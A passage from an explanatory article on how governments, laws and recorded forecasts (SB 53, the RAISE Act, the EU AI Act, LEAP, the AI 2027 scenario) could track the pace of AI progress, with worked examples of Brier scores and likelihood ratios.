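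The most radical option is to publish nearly everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests this in its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs would be visible to the public immediately. This would make progress much easier to measure, because outsiders wouldn't have to guess in advance which information would matter. Cotra likes the idea but acknowledges that it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and give up much of America's lead over China. She doesn't expect it to happen soon. METR is working on more limited arrangements, including a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

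### What governments collect now

In 2021 the researcher Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI's abilities and effects. They said ordinary policymaking was too slow to keep up with the technology, and that regular measurement would give governments earlier notice of opportunities and threats. In March 2025 METR advised the US government to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their research.

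Governments have since built part of this. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models and publishes many of the results, including those on its simulated networks. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements with companies and concentrates on national security, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Hatheway adds that most researchers who could evaluate leading models work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, at salaries that universities can't match.

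California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to requiring regular reports on unreleased models. Large developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency-services office, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential, and they cover risk, so they needn't include information about the pace of progress.

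New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also focuses on safety plans and reports of serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers inputs as well, by requiring some developers to document the computing power they used for training. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but don't have to publish it. A company could comply with all three laws without telling anyone how much faster its research had become.

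### Forecasts written down in advance

People tend to remember having expected whatever happened. A forecast recorded beforehand can't change in this way, so it is a useful check on anyone who claims to understand the pace of AI.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave it about 9%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached that standard. One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. These two forecasts score 0.96 and 0.83, both much worse than answering 50%, but one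 surprising result can't show that someone is a bad forecaster in general.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and successful forecasters where AI will be in six months, a year and five years. Besides benchmarks, the questions cover whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI and whether AI will be able to plan a real-world event. Participants also explain the views behind their answers. Cotra, who recently came third in a contest to predict AI progress during 2025, thinks LEAP may be the most flexible forecasting tool available.

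Forecasts can show which of two views of AI is doing better. Suppose people who expect rapid progress give each of five events a 60% chance, and people who expect slow progress give each 20%. If the events are independent and four of the five happen, that result is about 40 times as likely on the first view as on the second. But if all five depend on the same improvement in coding, they are closer to a single event, which would be only three times as likely on the first view. LEAP's wide range of questions should reduce this problem, although general progress in AI would still affect most of them.

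*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was specific enough to check. In it, AI companies automate their own research and progress becomes explosive during 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that the measurable ones were coming true at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace, while most of the others were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three. But Mother Jones reports that by November 2026 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". The group graded its own work and had to judge whether the vaguer predictions had come true, but anyone can compare the original text with what happened.

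Other recent warnings will be harder to grade. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that AI causes a disaster or overthrows a government within six months. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. Both warnings give a time frame but no probability. If nothing happens, Christiano could fairly say that a reasonable chance is not a certainty, and nobody could tell whether he had meant 5% or 40%.

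Recorded forecasts would also help prevent analysts from looking for a change of pace after seeing the data. An index that stands at 100 and gains 14 points a year should reach 114 in a year, or 128 if its pace has just doubled. An analyst could write down today that a score above 121 will count as evidence of acceleration. Noise of about 2 points is unlikely to push the score across that threshold, and the analyst can't later choose a starting date that gives a more exciting answer.
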